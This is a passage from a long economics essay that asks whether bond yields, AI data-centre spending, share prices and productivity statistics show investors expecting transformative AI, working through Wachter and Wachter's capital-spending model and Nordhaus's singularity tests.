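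So if investors in January saw no chance that AI would bring catastrophe or abundance, they must have put the chance at 9% or more by November. The November figure would have to be higher if they mainly expected abundance, which takes time to build up. If they already put the chance at 20% in January, it must have risen to at least 27% by November.

These figures are illustrations, not estimates, because they are calculated as if one cause produced the whole rise, when several others could explain much of it. An ordinary improvement in growth prospects would also be enough to produce the rise. With γ = 1, the ten-year yield rises by one percentage point if investors expect consumption to grow by 3% a year instead of 2%. The figures are not an upper limit either, because something else might have lowered yields at the same time.

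The rise in the thirty-year yield makes it less likely that investors suddenly came to expect transformative AI soon. If all the additional risk fell within the next ten years, the thirty-year yield should have risen only a third as much as the ten-year yield, but up to August they rose by about the same amount. Additional risk could explain both rises only if investors had raised their estimate of the yearly chance of doom or bliss by about half a percentage point for the next thirty years, or 14% in total. People who expect transformative AI soon usually put most of the risk in the first decade instead.

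Even so, the rise is awkward for anyone who took the low yields of 2023 as evidence of long timelines. If a low yield is evidence that investors don't expect transformative AI, a higher yield must be evidence, however weak, that they do. Suppose someone thinks there is a 20% chance that investors take transformative AI seriously, and is about to look up a yield that is equally likely to be above or below 2.5%. If a yield below 2.5% would lower her estimate to 15%, a yield above it must raise it to 25%. Otherwise she could predict, before looking, which way her estimate would move on average.

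Halperin answered in March that yields, though high, were still within the normal historical range. He attributed most of the rise since the pandemic to monetary policy and the fight against inflation. His answer is reasonable, because both 1.6% and 3% are far below the 17% or more that certainty of explosive growth within fifteen years would produce. But it also means that the low yields of 2023 mattered less than the essay suggested, since a yield of 3% then would have supported nearly the same conclusion. The evidence against confident expectations of transformative AI was, and still is, the absence of very high yields.

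Some people dismissed the argument in 2023 because they thought bond traders were ignoring AI. They also can't consistently cite the rise in yields as a sign that traders are now paying attention to AI, unless they explain why bond prices have become more informative.

The bet on rising real rates that Chow and colleagues described at the beginning of 2023 would have made money. A thirty-year inflation-linked bond with a single payment at maturity lost about a quarter of its real value by August 2026 as its yield rose from 1.6% to nearly 3%. But the bet would have made just as much if deficits or the Federal Reserve caused the whole rise, so the profit doesn't show that the reasoning about AI was right.

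## What AI investment and share prices imply about growth

Bond yields reflect the beliefs of everyone who lends to the US government, and most of these lenders have no special knowledge of AI. The companies that build data centres know much more about it, and they lose money if customers pay less for AI than expected. If these companies don't expect to lose money, their spending shows roughly how productive they think AI will be.

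In June 2026, Wachter and Wachter estimated on this basis that the largest spenders were investing as if productivity in the AI sector had risen 2.7-fold. One is a finance professor, and the other, her brother, works for the investment firm Point72.

### From spending to productivity

Wachter and Wachter added up the capital expenditure of Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle, mostly from company filings.

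| | 2022 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 (forecast) | 2027 (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spending, billions of dollars | 155 | 226 | 381 | 755 | 1,090 |
| Share of US GDP | 0.6% | 0.8% | 1.2% | 2.4% | 3.4% |

(The companies spend some of this money abroad, so the shares of GDP are approximate.)

Their model divides the economy into an AI sector and everything else. Output in each sector depends on its capital K and its productivity z:

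output = z^(2/3) × K^(1/3).

An extra dollar of capital then adds ⅓(z/K)^(2/3) dollars to yearly output, and firms keep investing until this equals the yearly cost of that capital. In the AI sector, equipment loses a quarter of its value each year and investors require a 15% return, so the last dollar invested must add 40 cents a year. This fixes the ratio of z to K, so if firms' productivity doubles, they want twice as much capital.

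The next step is to work out how much more capital the firms want. Wachter and Wachter assume that the $155 billion spent in 2022 just replaced what had worn out, which puts the capital stock at 155/0.25 = $620 billion. Suppose productivity then rises x-fold. In the first year, the firms spend $155 billion on replacement and 620(x − 1) on expansion. In each of the next three years they spend 155x on replacing parts of the larger stock. Actual and planned spending for 2024 to 2027 comes to $2,452 billion, so

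155 + 620(x − 1) + 3 × 155x = 2,452,

which gives x ≈ 2.7.

This shortcut assumes that all the expansion happens in the first year. Actual spending has accelerated, so less of the new equipment will have worn out by 2027 than the shortcut implies. Calculating the capital stock year by year gives about $2.2 trillion at the end of 2027, 3.5 times the original stock. Wachter and Wachter accept that more accurate timing would make the estimated boom larger.

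The effect on the whole economy is much smaller because the AI sector produced only about 3.1% of output before the boom. If the sector grows 2.7-fold, it adds about 5% (3.1% × 1.7) to GDP by 2030, or 0.8 percentage points a year. In The Capitol Forum's *Transcript of Conference Call on AI Investment* (2026), Jessica Wachter compares this gain to the information technology boom of the 1990s. The gain is still several times the task-based estimate by the economist Daron Acemoglu, who expects AI to raise productivity by about 0.7% over ten years.

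### What the spending data leave open

The paper's full range is 5 to 58 percentage points of extra growth by 2030. Only the bottom of that range comes from the spending data. The rest comes from assuming a 50% chance of a further 2.7-fold boom in 2029 and a 50% chance of another in 2030.

| Scenario | Further booms | Probability | AI share of output | Extra GDP by 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate | 0 | 25% | 8% | 5% |
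| Transformative | 1 | 50% | 19% | 20% |
| Singularity | 2 | 25% | 39% | 58% |

The average over the three scenarios is about 26%, and the further booms account for four-fifths of it. If each further boom had a 10% chance instead of 50%, the average would be about 8.5%.

Jessica Wachter defends the 50% by arguing that nobody knows what will happen and that a coin flip is the best way to model this. But one coin flip a year gives a 75% chance of at least one more boom within two years, which is a strong prediction. *Brief #13* from Windfall Trust, which studies the economics of AI, treats the moderate scenario as the most useful one for decisions and the other two as tail risks. That seems a better reading of the evidence, although the paper itself gives the moderate scenario only a 25% chance.

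Even in the "singularity," growth falls well short of the 30% a year that Chow and colleagues use to define transformative AI. An extra 58% over seven years averages less than 7% a year, though most of it would come in the last few years. But the model could understate growth because it leaves out any benefit to other industries from cheaper AI.

The result also depends on the 2027 spending estimate, which makes up 44% of the four-year total. None of the five companies had published a spending plan for that year, so Wachter and Wachter estimated spending from signed leases, customer contracts and recent trends. Applying the same method to 2024–2026 alone gives a productivity rise of 2.0 instead of 2.7.

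So far, the estimate looks about right. Fitzgerald (2026) reports in *Follow the CAPEX* that at the end of October the four companies other than Oracle planned to spend $720–740 billion in 2026, compared with about $640 billion in January and the $690 billion that Wachter and Wachter used. They spent over $210 billion in the third quarter alone, 84% more than a year earlier. Amazon expects to spend "meaningfully more" in 2027, and Fitzgerald thinks the four will probably reach a trillion dollars. Bank of America estimates $1,163 billion for the large cloud companies, according to LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* (2026). If these newer figures hold, they imply that productivity will rise about 2.8-fold.

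Another well-known result of the paper, long-run growth of about 7% a year, comes from share prices, not investment. In May 2026, companies in the S&P 500 were paying dividends worth about 1.1% of their share prices. If investors require a real return of about 8%, dividends must grow by about 7% a year to provide the rest. A 4% yearly chance of another 2.7-fold boom would produce that growth on average, so Wachter and Wachter use 4% for the years after 2030.

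This step is weak because it treats the dividends of all large companies as coming from the AI sector. Companies also buy back their own shares, which makes dividends per share grow faster than total dividends. If investors accepted a return of 6%, the implied growth would be 5% and the implied chance of a boom would be 3%. And the whole economy would approach 7% growth only once AI made up nearly all of it.

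### Why such a boom would hardly show in bonds

Wachter and Wachter then calculate how a 4% yearly chance of a boom would change interest rates. They use recursive preferences, with risk aversion set at γ = 3 and willingness to shift consumption between years set at ψ = 1. The changes below are in percentage points.

| Size of the AI sector | Safe interest rate | Equity premium |
|---|---|---|
| Moderate scenario | +0.18 | +0.03 |
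| Transformative scenario | +0.37 | +0.16 |
| Singularity scenario | +0.55 | +0.61 |
| AI is the whole economy | +0.53 | +3.14 |

The paper's summary reports the figures in the last row, a rise of about half a percentage point in the safe rate and 3 points in the equity premium. An investor who expects only the moderate scenario should hardly change what she pays for bonds or shares.

In the last row, each year brings a 4% chance that consumption will jump by 93%, which adds 3.7 percentage points to average growth. If that growth were certain, the safe rate would also rise by about 3.7 points. Precautionary saving makes the rise much smaller, especially when people are cautious. With γ = 1 the rate rises by 1.95 points, and with γ = 3 by only 0.53. Shares pay most after a boom, when people are already rich, so investors require a higher expected return to hold them. (Chen's model has the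 opposite result for AI shares, because there a boom makes the typical household poorer.)

The half-point figure depends heavily on these preferences. Under the simpler assumption that ψ = 1/γ, with γ = 3, the same 4% chance would raise the safe rate by 3.5 points.

Wachter and Wachter estimate that a lower risk of government default could offset 20 to 40 basis points of the rise in US yields. The remaining 10 to 30 basis points would be impossible to detect in a real yield that rose by almost one percentage point in 2026. So if the preferences they assume are right, companies and bondholders could agree completely about AI and yields would still look normal.

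### Could firms be spending for other reasons?

The calculation assumes that the last dollar spent just breaks even. If firms expect to profit on that dollar too, they must expect an even larger rise in productivity. *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (2026) provides some evidence for this, finding that a new data centre typically brings in more than it cost within a few quarters.

However, part of that revenue may come from the cloud companies' own money. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) describes how cloud companies buy stakes in AI developers, which then spend the money on cloud services, mostly from the same companies. The developers can keep paying only if their own customers eventually pay them enough.

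Rivalry could lead firms to spend far more than the technology justifies. Suppose five equal firms share a market that isn't growing, and each expects the other four to fail. Each would invest enough to serve five times its current sales. An economist who looked at their total spending would wrongly infer that they expected the whole market to grow fivefold.

Wachter and Wachter consider this possibility by repeating their calculation for each firm separately, as if it expected to be the only survivor. The implied rise in productivity is 2.0-fold for Amazon, 2.5 for Meta, 3.1 for Alphabet, 3.6 for Microsoft and 6.1 for Oracle. They conclude that the implied jump is large even firm by firm, but a firm that hopes to take its rivals' customers would produce the same figures without any rise in the productivity of AI.

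Firms may also invest to keep their existing customers. *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* (2026) points out that a cloud company may lose business if it stops investing, but that investing to keep that business can still earn a poor return. In *Janus-Faced Technological Progress and the Arms Race* (2026), the firm with the best AI model earns so much more than the others that every firm invests as much as it can, and most lose money.

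Cheap finance is a less convincing explanation. If investors had lowered the return they require from 15% to 10%, firms would want 22% more capital at the same productivity, and the implied boom would shrink from 2.7-fold to 2.2-fold. The required return would have to fall below zero to explain the whole increase in capital, and real interest rates have risen. The model also leaves out any expectation that the government will rescue failing companies, which would be a different kind of subsidy.

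Assumptions about equipment matter about as much. Wachter and Wachter assume that AI capital lasts four years, but buildings and power connections last far longer than chips. When they allow for this, they get a 2.2-fold rise. Adjusting the 2022 figure works in the other direction, because it includes Amazon's warehouses and other spending unrelated to AI. If $100 billion of each year's spending had nothing to do with AI, the rest would have grown much faster and the implied rise would be 5.8-fold, though in a much smaller sector. Spending can also rise because companies pay more for the same chips, without expanding. Meta raised its 2026 forecast in April mainly because components had become more expensive.

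Firms might also be building for a boom they only hope for. In the model, a 50% chance of another boom next year makes firms want 78% more capital today, because they would lose sales if the boom came and they weren't ready. Wachter and Wachter assume that firms began to consider such booms only in 2028. If firms already saw that chance in 2027, the productivity rise so far would need to be only about 1.5-fold. The spending would then still be evidence of high hopes for AI, but much weaker evidence that the moderate scenario is secure.

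Shareholders may also disagree with the managers who decide how much to build. The four companies' free cash flow, the money left after investment, fell to $62 billion in the year to September 2026, from $209 billion a year earlier, according to Fitzgerald. In the third quarter it was negative at Amazon, Alphabet and Meta. LaC News24 reports that Alphabet's shares fell over 12% on the first trading day after its results, while those of Microsoft, which can still pay for its own expansion, hardly moved. This suggests that some shareholders doubt the spending will pay off, but the evidence isn't clear, because Alphabet hadn't changed its spending plan for 2026 and had already warned of a significant increase in 2027.

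Spending can also understate what companies expect from AI, because managers may be too cautious or a company with little competition may build less to keep prices high. But most of the doubts suggest that the 2.7-fold figure is too high, so it is better read as what companies must achieve to avoid losses than as a forecast.

### Railways and fibre-optic cables

AI investment is already large by historical standards. Telecommunications investment peaked at about 1.5% of US GDP in the late 1990s, when companies laid far more fibre-optic cable than customers then needed. The five AI companies are on course to invest the equivalent of 2.4% of US GDP in 2026.

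The telecommunications boom shows how this method can mislead. An economist using it in 1999 would have inferred that demand would soon justify all the cable being laid, and many investors who believed this lost their money. Jessica Wachter agrees that companies overinvested, but notes that all the cables are in use today. She warns against learning too much from the episode, since companies can also invest too little.

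Wachter and Wachter consider the American railways the closest precedent. The network grew from about 9,000 miles of track in 1850 to 164,000 in 1890 and 254,000 in 1916. It has since shrunk to about 93,000, but most of the decline came decades after the boom, when traffic moved to cars and motorways. They conclude that the gain in productivity was real even though companies eventually abandoned much of the track.

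That is fair, but it doesn't show that the people who paid for the track got their money back, which inferring growth from investment requires. A railway can keep running after its original owners have lost everything. Railways' effect on growth was also modest compared with the rates discussed in the AI debate. GDP per person rose 2.8-fold between 1850 and 1910, or about 1.7% a year, and railways were only one of the causes.

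AI chips have a much shorter useful life than cables or railway lines, which can still gain customers decades after they are built. If a chip lasts four years, a company that buys one in 2026 has to recover the cost by about 2030. Companies that have built too much will therefore find out sooner, and less of what they built will be useful later.

### Why share prices are a poor guide to timelines

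Whether faster growth raises or lowers share prices depends on ψ, because the discount rate rises along with profits. Without risk, that rate is r = ρ + g/ψ. A share whose dividends grow at the same rate g for ever is worth 1/(r − g) times its yearly dividend, so

price / dividend = 1 / (ρ + g/ψ − g).

The table shows the result for ρ = 3%.

| ψ | Ratio with 2% growth | Ratio with 5% growth |
|---|---|---|
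| 0.5 | 20 | 12.5 |
| 1 | 33 | 33 |
| 1.5 | 43 | 75 |

The same good news lowers share prices by more than a third if people are reluctant to shift consumption between years, and raises them by three-quarters if they are fairly willing. Chow and colleagues note that macroeconomists usually choose a value of ψ below 1 and finance researchers one above 1. (One sentence in their 2023 draft gives the effect the wrong way round, but the example that follows it is right.)

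This causes a problem for Wachter and Wachter, who use ψ = 1 to calculate interest rates. In that calculation, a claim on all future consumption is priced at 49.5 times current consumption, with or without AI. But they infer their 4% chance of a boom from the high price of shares relative to dividends. That inference works only if the return investors require stays the same when expected growth rises.

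Extinction risk makes share prices even harder to interpret, because it raises the discount rate without raising dividends. With ψ = 1.5, a rise in expected growth from 2% to 5% together with a new extinction risk of 1% a year would leave the price-dividend ratio unchanged at 43. The safe interest rate would rise by 3 percentage points, 2 from faster growth and 1 from extinction risk.

The companies that build transformative AI might also not keep the profits. Chow and colleagues mention that OpenAI had capped its investors' profits, that other developers might promise to give away very large gains, and that a government might seize a company with such a powerful technology. They also object that the winner might not be listed on a stock exchange, but this objection is weaker now that Anthropic and SpaceX, which owns xAI, have sold shares to the public. Competition could also pass most of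 the gains to customers. If AI cuts the cost of drafting a contract from $500 to $50 and rival AI companies push the price down to $50, the client saves $450 and no AI company earns anything extra.

Land avoids some of these difficulties, since landowners could gain enormously if AI can replace workers but not land. Higher interest rates and any risk of extinction would still lower its price.

### Which companies gained

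Comparisons between companies are more informative, because a change in the general discount rate affects all of them. In *Generative AI and Firm Values*, Eisfeldt, Schubert and colleagues (2024) measured how much of each company's work ChatGPT could help with. They had a language model rate 19,265 tasks from 923 occupations, then combined the ratings with data on the jobs each company's employees do. In the two weeks after ChatGPT's release, shares in the most exposed fifth of companies rose 0.44 percentage points a day more than those in the least exposed fifth, or almost 5% in total.

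The gap remained among companies in the same industry and when technology companies were left out. It seems to reflect expected savings on wages. Over the following months, employers advertised fewer jobs in the exposed occupations, and hourly wages there fell slightly relative to those in other occupations. Profits at the exposed companies rose. Investors therefore seem to have expected owners to gain more than workers. In Maresca's 2026 model, that kind of boom leaves bond yields low.

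But a gap in share price gains between two groups of companies shows nothing about the economy as a whole. The gap would be five percentage points if exposed companies had gained 10% and the others 5%, and investors would probably have become more optimistic about total profits. It would also be five points if exposed companies had gained 2% and the others had lost 3%, but then investors might have expected AI only to move profits from some companies to others.

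Borri, Liu and Tsyvinski (2026), in *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure*, studied a longer period, from January 2024 to April 2026. They measured how closely each company's share price followed weekly growth in AI use on OpenRouter, a service that passes customers' requests to more than 400 AI models and handles about 2% of the world's AI use. Shares in the fifth of companies that followed this growth most closely went on to return 0.604 percentage points a week more than shares in the fifth that followed it least.

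This gap could be a reward for bearing the risk that AI disappoints, or investors may have repeatedly underestimated the companies that benefit from AI. The second explanation seems more likely to account for most of the gap, because 0.6 points a week adds up to more than 35% a year, far too much for a normal risk premium. The gap was also larger around releases of leading models, at 1.7% over five days. Andrews and Farboodi found no unusual movement in the S&P 500 around such releases, which makes sense if gains for some companies offset losses for others.

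Investment and share prices can affect each other, though, so they are not independent evidence about growth. *The Rise of Agents and the Labor Market* (2026) finds that companies whose shares are more exposed to AI increased their investment more between late 2025 and mid-2026, though not their research spending. High share prices make it easier to raise money for data centres, and new data centres can encourage investors to pay more for the shares. If companies and investors are both too optimistic, each group's decisions will seem to confirm the other's view.

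## What productivity and growth statistics can show in advance

Productivity and growth statistics measure what the economy has already produced, so they don't depend on optimism in the same way. That also means they can warn of explosive growth only if it builds up gradually or if something else in the economy changes first.

### How one slow task can hold back output

Suppose a company needs 100 hours of work to supply a heating system. AI can do the 80 hours of calculations, drawings and paperwork, but people have to do the 20 hours of installation. If AI is ten times faster than people, its part takes 8 hours, so each system takes 28 hours and the company can supply 3.6 times as many. If AI becomes a hundred times faster than people, each system takes 20.8 hours and the company can supply 4.8 times as many. Output can't rise more than fivefold however fast AI becomes, because installation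 still takes 20 hours.

Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones applied this idea to economic growth in 2017. When some tasks become very cheap, the tasks that are hard to improve account for a growing share of costs and increasingly determine how fast the economy grows. AI could therefore improve rapidly for years while economic growth stayed ordinary.

How much a slow task matters depends on how easily people can do without it, which economists measure by the elasticity of substitution. People spend a growing share of their money on whatever becomes cheaper if the elasticity is above 1, and a shrinking share if it is below 1. The table shows the factor by which total output grows in an economy that initially spends equal amounts on two kinds of work, only one of which AI can do.

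| Increase in the automated work | Elasticity 0.5 | Elasticity 1 | Elasticity 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10-fold | 1.8 | 3.2 | 4.3 |
| 100-fold | 2.0 | 10 | 30 |
| 1,000-fold | 2.0 | 32 | 266 |

Bottlenecks can also make growth arrive late and suddenly, because automating the last tasks raises the limit on output far more than automating the first. If robots learn to do 10 of the 20 hours of installation, the limit on the heating company's output doubles, from five times the original level to ten. It doubles again when they take over another 5 hours.

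### Nordhaus's tests

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, Nordhaus (2017) looked for signs that the American economy was heading for explosive growth, which he defined as more than 20% a year. His model combines "information capital", which improves rapidly, with labour, which stands for everything else. If the elasticity of substitution between them is above 1, information capital earns a growing share of income, and because it also helps to produce more of itself, growth accelerates without limit. If the elasticity is below 1, better computers eventually make no difference to growth.

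In his example, where the elasticity is 1.25 and capital improves by 10% a year, growth becomes explosive after about 70 years. Wages also grow explosively, even though nearly all income goes to the owners of capital by then.

He proposed six tests, most of which should turn positive well before growth explodes. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* (2026) updates three of them and adds other measures, such as electricity generation.

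| Test | Why it matters | Nordhaus, 2017 | Stanford Digital Economy Lab, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elasticity between capital and labour is above 1 | Otherwise labour remains a bottleneck | Unclear, close to 1 | Dropped: hard to measure |
| Productivity growth is rising | Explosive growth has to pass through fast growth | No | No break from recent levels |
| Capital's share of income is rising | Machines do more of the work | Yes, slowly | Strong evidence |
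| Capital is growing ever faster relative to output | Machines build more machines | No | Dropped: could go either way |
| Information capital is a rising share of all capital | Companies switch to what improves fastest | Yes, slowly | Mild to strong evidence |
| Unmeasured gains show up in other industries | Official figures may miss progress in computing | No | Dropped: no regular data |

Nordhaus also checked whether consumers switch to goods that become cheaper. Across 89 categories of spending since 1929, the categories whose prices fell fastest lost a little of their share of spending, which suggests an elasticity below 1. The effect was tiny, slowing consumption growth by about 0.1 percentage points a year.

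In "Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?", William Nordhaus concluded that explosive growth was not near. In his model, growth passes 20% a year when capital's share of income passes 80%. That share had been rising by nearly half a percentage point a year since 2000. At that rate, it would reach 80% around 2100.

Labour received 53.0% of the output of American businesses outside farming in the third quarter of 2026, according to The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026), which leaves 47% for capital. At the rate Nordhaus used, capital's share would take another 70 years to reach 80%, so the projected date has barely changed in nine years. To reach 80% by 2036, the share would have to rise seven times as fast.

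But a straight-line extrapolation can't predict a break in the trend. Suppose information capital earns 5% of income and its quantity, adjusted for quality, grows by 20% a year, adding about one percentage point to economic growth. If its share of income rises slowly, growth also speeds up slowly, and the rising share gives decades of warning. But if a breakthrough doubles the adjusted quantity in a single year, information capital adds nearly four points to growth that year, while its share rises only to 5.7% (with an elasticity of 1.25).

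### Twelve indicators in 2026

Of the twelve series that the Stanford Digital Economy Lab follows, two showed strong evidence of a transformation on 1 July 2026, four showed mild evidence, and six, including output and productivity growth, were neutral. The lab found no decisive evidence overall.

Even the two strong results provide little evidence about AI. The lab rates a series as strong if it is higher than 95% of the values predicted from its behaviour up to 2019, but these predictions assume that the series stopped trending in 2010. A series can therefore score highly just by continuing to rise as it had before, as both strong series did. These were capital's share of income and the share of software and research in companies' assets. The lab chose this method because it regards a persistent trend as evidence, but a trend that began long before ChatGPT probably has causes other than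 AI.

One of the lab's additions is more closely connected to explosive growth. It estimates the share of each dollar spent on electronics that goes to owners of capital, after following the money through every supplier. If that share reached 100%, machines would be making machines without human work. So far, it has been flat or slightly falling.

The lab also counts the ten-year real interest rate as mild evidence, partly because of Chow and colleagues' argument. Anyone who already treats high bond yields as a sign of transformative AI should leave this indicator out to avoid double-counting.

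### Why estimates of AI's effect differ so much

Task-based estimates multiply the share of the economy's costs that AI affects by the percentage it saves on them. If AI affects 5% of costs and cuts them by 15%, productivity rises by about 0.75%. Daron Acemoglu used figures close to these in 2024 to estimate a gain of roughly 0.7% over ten years. Those figures reflected the language models of that time, so the estimate is now mainly of historical interest. If AI affected half of all costs and cut them by half, total costs would fall by a quarter and the same method would give a productivity gain of a third, or 2.9% a year for ten years.

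Newer evidence suggests much larger savings in at least one occupation. Mukherjee's *The AI productivity boom has begun* describes a study by Alex Blumenfeld, Jonathon Hazell and two other economists, who examined whether share prices respond more to AI progress at companies that spend more on programmers' pay. They left out software companies and chip suppliers, which gain from AI in other ways. Between November 2022 and December 2025, investors' expectations rose by an amount equivalent to AI permanently making software engineering 32.6% more productive. If software engineering makes up 1% of the economy's costs, this alone would add 0.3% to output, nearly half of Acemoglu's total. But the study measures what investors expect, and companies may not have achieved most of these gains yet.

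Growth estimates depend most on whether they assume AI speeds up research, especially research on AI. In a task-based estimate, AI makes existing work cheaper, and the gains stop once companies have adopted it. If AI also produces better AI, each improvement can lead to further gains.

Suppose AI does all the research on AI, and the first doubling of its efficiency takes a year. The same chips can then do twice as much research in the same time. If each doubling requires 1.5 times as much research as the one before, the second takes nine months and the third less than seven. Progress keeps accelerating and would, in theory, become infinitely fast within four years. If each doubling instead requires three times as much research, the second takes 18 months and the third 27, so progress slows down.

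*Transformative AI* (Korinek 2026), a lecture at the Bank of England, identifies these feedback loops as what would drive a take-off in growth. Bottlenecks apply to these loops too. If AI research needs experiments that take a fixed amount of time, the experiments will eventually limit its speed. Even if an AI improved itself very quickly, physical work such as installing heating systems would have to wait for people to do it.

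Anthropic's economists have modelled an extreme scenario in which AI greatly speeds up science. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Co-Founder Jack Clark Sees AI Driving US GDP Toward $44 Trillion* (2026) reports that in this scenario American GDP reaches about $44 trillion by 2030, up from $31 trillion now. That is growth of more than 9% a year.

### Building data centres and using AI

AI can raise GDP because companies build data centres or because people use AI to produce more. Only the second is evidence that AI makes the economy more productive, but so far the first is easier to see in the statistics.

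Spending on data centres overstates their contribution to GDP because much of the equipment comes from abroad. Suppose a company spends $100 million on a data centre, including $60 million on imported servers. Investment rises by $100 million, but GDP rises by only $40 million because statisticians subtract imports, which were produced in other countries.

Estimates of AI's contribution to growth vary widely, partly because some don't subtract imports. The economist Jason Furman calculated that technology equipment and software accounted for 92% of growth in early 2025, according to Zacks (2026). His figure includes software unrelated to AI and doesn't subtract imports. In *AI will drive the economy in 2026, for better or worse*, Naroff (2026) attributes about a quarter of growth in the first half of 2025 to AI-related spending. Wachter and Wachter cite an estimate of one-fifth for the year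 to the fourth quarter, when GDP grew by 2.2%. One-fifth of that growth is about 0.4 percentage points, the same as the estimate for 2025 in Oxford Economics' *US AI Tracker* (2026).

A contribution's share of growth can be misleading when growth is slow. A contribution of 0.4 percentage points is a fifth of growth if the economy grows by 2%, but four-fifths if it grows by 0.5%.

Construction adds to growth only while spending keeps rising. According to Understanding AI's *19 charts that explain the state of AI* (2026), capital expenditure by the five largest technology companies rose by about one percentage point of US GDP between 2025 and the first nine months of 2026. If 60% of the increase went on imports, it added about 0.4 points to GDP, and somewhat less after allowing for data centres abroad. If spending then stayed at the same share of GDP, it would grow only as fast as the rest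 of the economy and do almost nothing to raise the growth rate.

Once a data centre opens, it sells computing and AI services. *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* calculates that these sales could soon add about as much to GDP as the investment has. But this depends on who buys the services. If a law firm pays $1 million for AI but doesn't produce more or save on anything else, the AI company's contribution to GDP rises by up to $1 million and the law firm's falls by $1 million. AI used by businesses can raise GDP much only if those businesses become more productive.

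### Productivity and wages in late 2026

The overall figures show little sign of this. The table shows the yearly growth in output per hour in American businesses outside farming, using data from The Tribune and the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026).

| Period | Productivity growth per year |
|---|---|
| 1947 to mid-2026 | 2.1% |
| Late 2007 to late 2019 | 1.5% |
| Late 2019 to the third quarter of 2026 | 2.2% |
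| Year to the third quarter of 2026 | 2.1% |
| Third quarter of 2026 alone, as a yearly rate | 3.6% |

Productivity growth has recovered from the weak years before the pandemic, but only to its long-run average. The latest quarter's 3.6% means little because quarterly figures vary so much, ranging in 2025 from −1.0% to 5.2% for businesses including farms.

In February, Erik Brynjolfsson, who directs the Stanford lab, was already arguing that a lasting rise had begun, pointing to a doubling of productivity growth in 2025 (Ma, 2026, *One of Stanford's original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun*). Later official figures instead show business productivity growth slowing from 3.0% in 2024 to 2.2% in 2025. In the Federal Reserve staff paper *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) suggest that the recent productivity improvement probably has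 causes that predate the spread of generative AI. They find that most companies use AI lightly or not at all.

Labour's share of output is the lowest since records began in 1947, but inflation explains much of the latest fall. In the year to the second quarter of 2026, labour costs per unit of output rose by 1.4%, while the prices businesses charged rose by 4.7%. This reduced labour's share by about 1.7 percentage points, over three times the yearly trend Nordhaus found. Productivity grew at its normal rate over that year, so the fall was unusually large because prices rose faster than wages. Automation could have contributed by weakening workers' bargaining power, but a burst of inflation can also lower labour's share without any AI.

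### What the statistics miss

Official figures can miss gains from free or better services. If someone gets advice from a free chatbot instead of paying an accountant $200, measured output may fall even though the customer is better off. If a $10 AI translation replaces a $1,000 human one, statisticians who count the two as the same service record a large fall in price and no loss of output. If they count the AI translation as a different product, they record a fall in output of almost $1,000.

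Nordhaus pointed out that mismeasured quality matters mainly for things consumers buy. If statisticians underestimate how much a company's software has improved, the extra output the company produces with it still appears in the company's productivity. He looked for such unexplained gains outside the technology industry and found no broad improvement up to 2014. Measurement errors also couldn't hide explosive growth for long. If the American economy were growing by 10% a year while the official figure was 2%, statisticians would be missing about another $2.5 trillion of output each year.

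Hidden investment is a more plausible reason for a delay. Suppose ten of a company's 100 employees spend a year reorganising its work around AI. The company sells less that year, and official statistics mostly don't count the new way of working as an asset, so productivity appears to fall by about 10%. When the reorganisation starts to raise sales, productivity appears to rise for no visible reason. Brynjolfsson calls this pattern the "J-curve" and believes the economy has reached the rising part. If he is right, productivity statistics understated the benefits of AI in its early years and will overstate its progress later.

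Revisions add uncertainty. In March 2026, the Bureau of Labor Statistics (2026) reduced its figures for hours worked in 2024 and 2025 without changing output, which raised average productivity growth since late 2019 from 2.0% to 2.2%. In November, it raised its estimate of productivity growth in the second quarter of 2026 from 1.4% to 2.1%. It must also have revised labour's share for that quarter upwards, because it first reported 52.8% but later called the third quarter's 53.0% the lowest on record.

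### How early the warning could be

Even with perfect data, economists need time to tell a lasting change in productivity growth from a few good years. If yearly growth normally varies with a standard deviation of 1.2 percentage points, they need about six years to be reasonably confident that its average has risen from 2% to 3%, but only one year to detect a rise to 5%. Productivity statistics would therefore take years to confirm a moderate AI boom but would reveal a large one soon after it started.

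How long the economy would then take to reach explosive growth depends on the pace of automation. Suppose AI takes over 2% of today's work each year at no cost, and the people who did it move to the remaining tasks. Output per person grows by about 2% in the first year, much as it does now. Growth reaches 5% after 29 years, 10% after 39 and 30% after 46, so growth of 5% would give 17 years' warning of growth of 30%. If AI took over 5% of today's work each year, growth would pass 5% in the first year and reach 30% about 15 years later. If AI also sped up its own development, the warning could shrink to a few years or less.

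Other changes might come before faster growth. Korinek expects a take-off to begin with money, chips, energy and talent flowing into AI and rapid advances in what AI can do. Faster progress in other sciences, falling pay for mental work and self-replicating robots would follow, and rapid economic growth would come last. The first of these changes is clearly under way. Asianet Newsable reports that Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, says "the singularity is here" and expects science as a whole to speed up in the coming years. But even if bottlenecks kept growth at 3% for decades, companies would still invest heavily in AI, and scientists might still make discoveries faster.

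## Whether markets are able to price a distant transformation

If rapid growth is the last change to arrive, growth statistics can't give much warning of it. Bond prices could, but only if investors look decades ahead and bet enough money on what they expect.

### Reasons to trust bond prices

If yields had risen by three percentage points at the start of 2023, private investors in Treasury debt would have lost about $2 trillion. They held about $17 trillion of it, with an average duration of about four years. Duration is the average number of years until a bond's payments arrive, and a bond loses roughly that percentage of its value for each point that yields rise, so the loss would have been about 12%. Chow and colleagues' estimate of $1 trillion is lower because it counts only the bonds that mature in more than ten years, which account for slightly more than half of the loss.

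The three points come from a model of how high yields would be if investors believed various AI forecasts. In the model, transformative AI has an 85% chance of raising growth to 30% a year and a 15% chance of causing extinction. Until it arrives, growth stays at 1.8%. With ρ = 1% and γ = 1, the thirty-year real yield is 2.8% if investors see no chance of transformative AI. The table shows how much higher the yield is if they see some chance of it.

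| Chance of transformative AI | Rise in thirty-year yield, percentage points |
|---|---|
| 10% by 2043 | 0.5 |
| 20% by 2043 | 1.1 |
| 45% by 2043 (close to Cotra's forecast) | about 3 |
| 50% by 2032 | 6.5 |
| 50% by 2027 | 13.0 |

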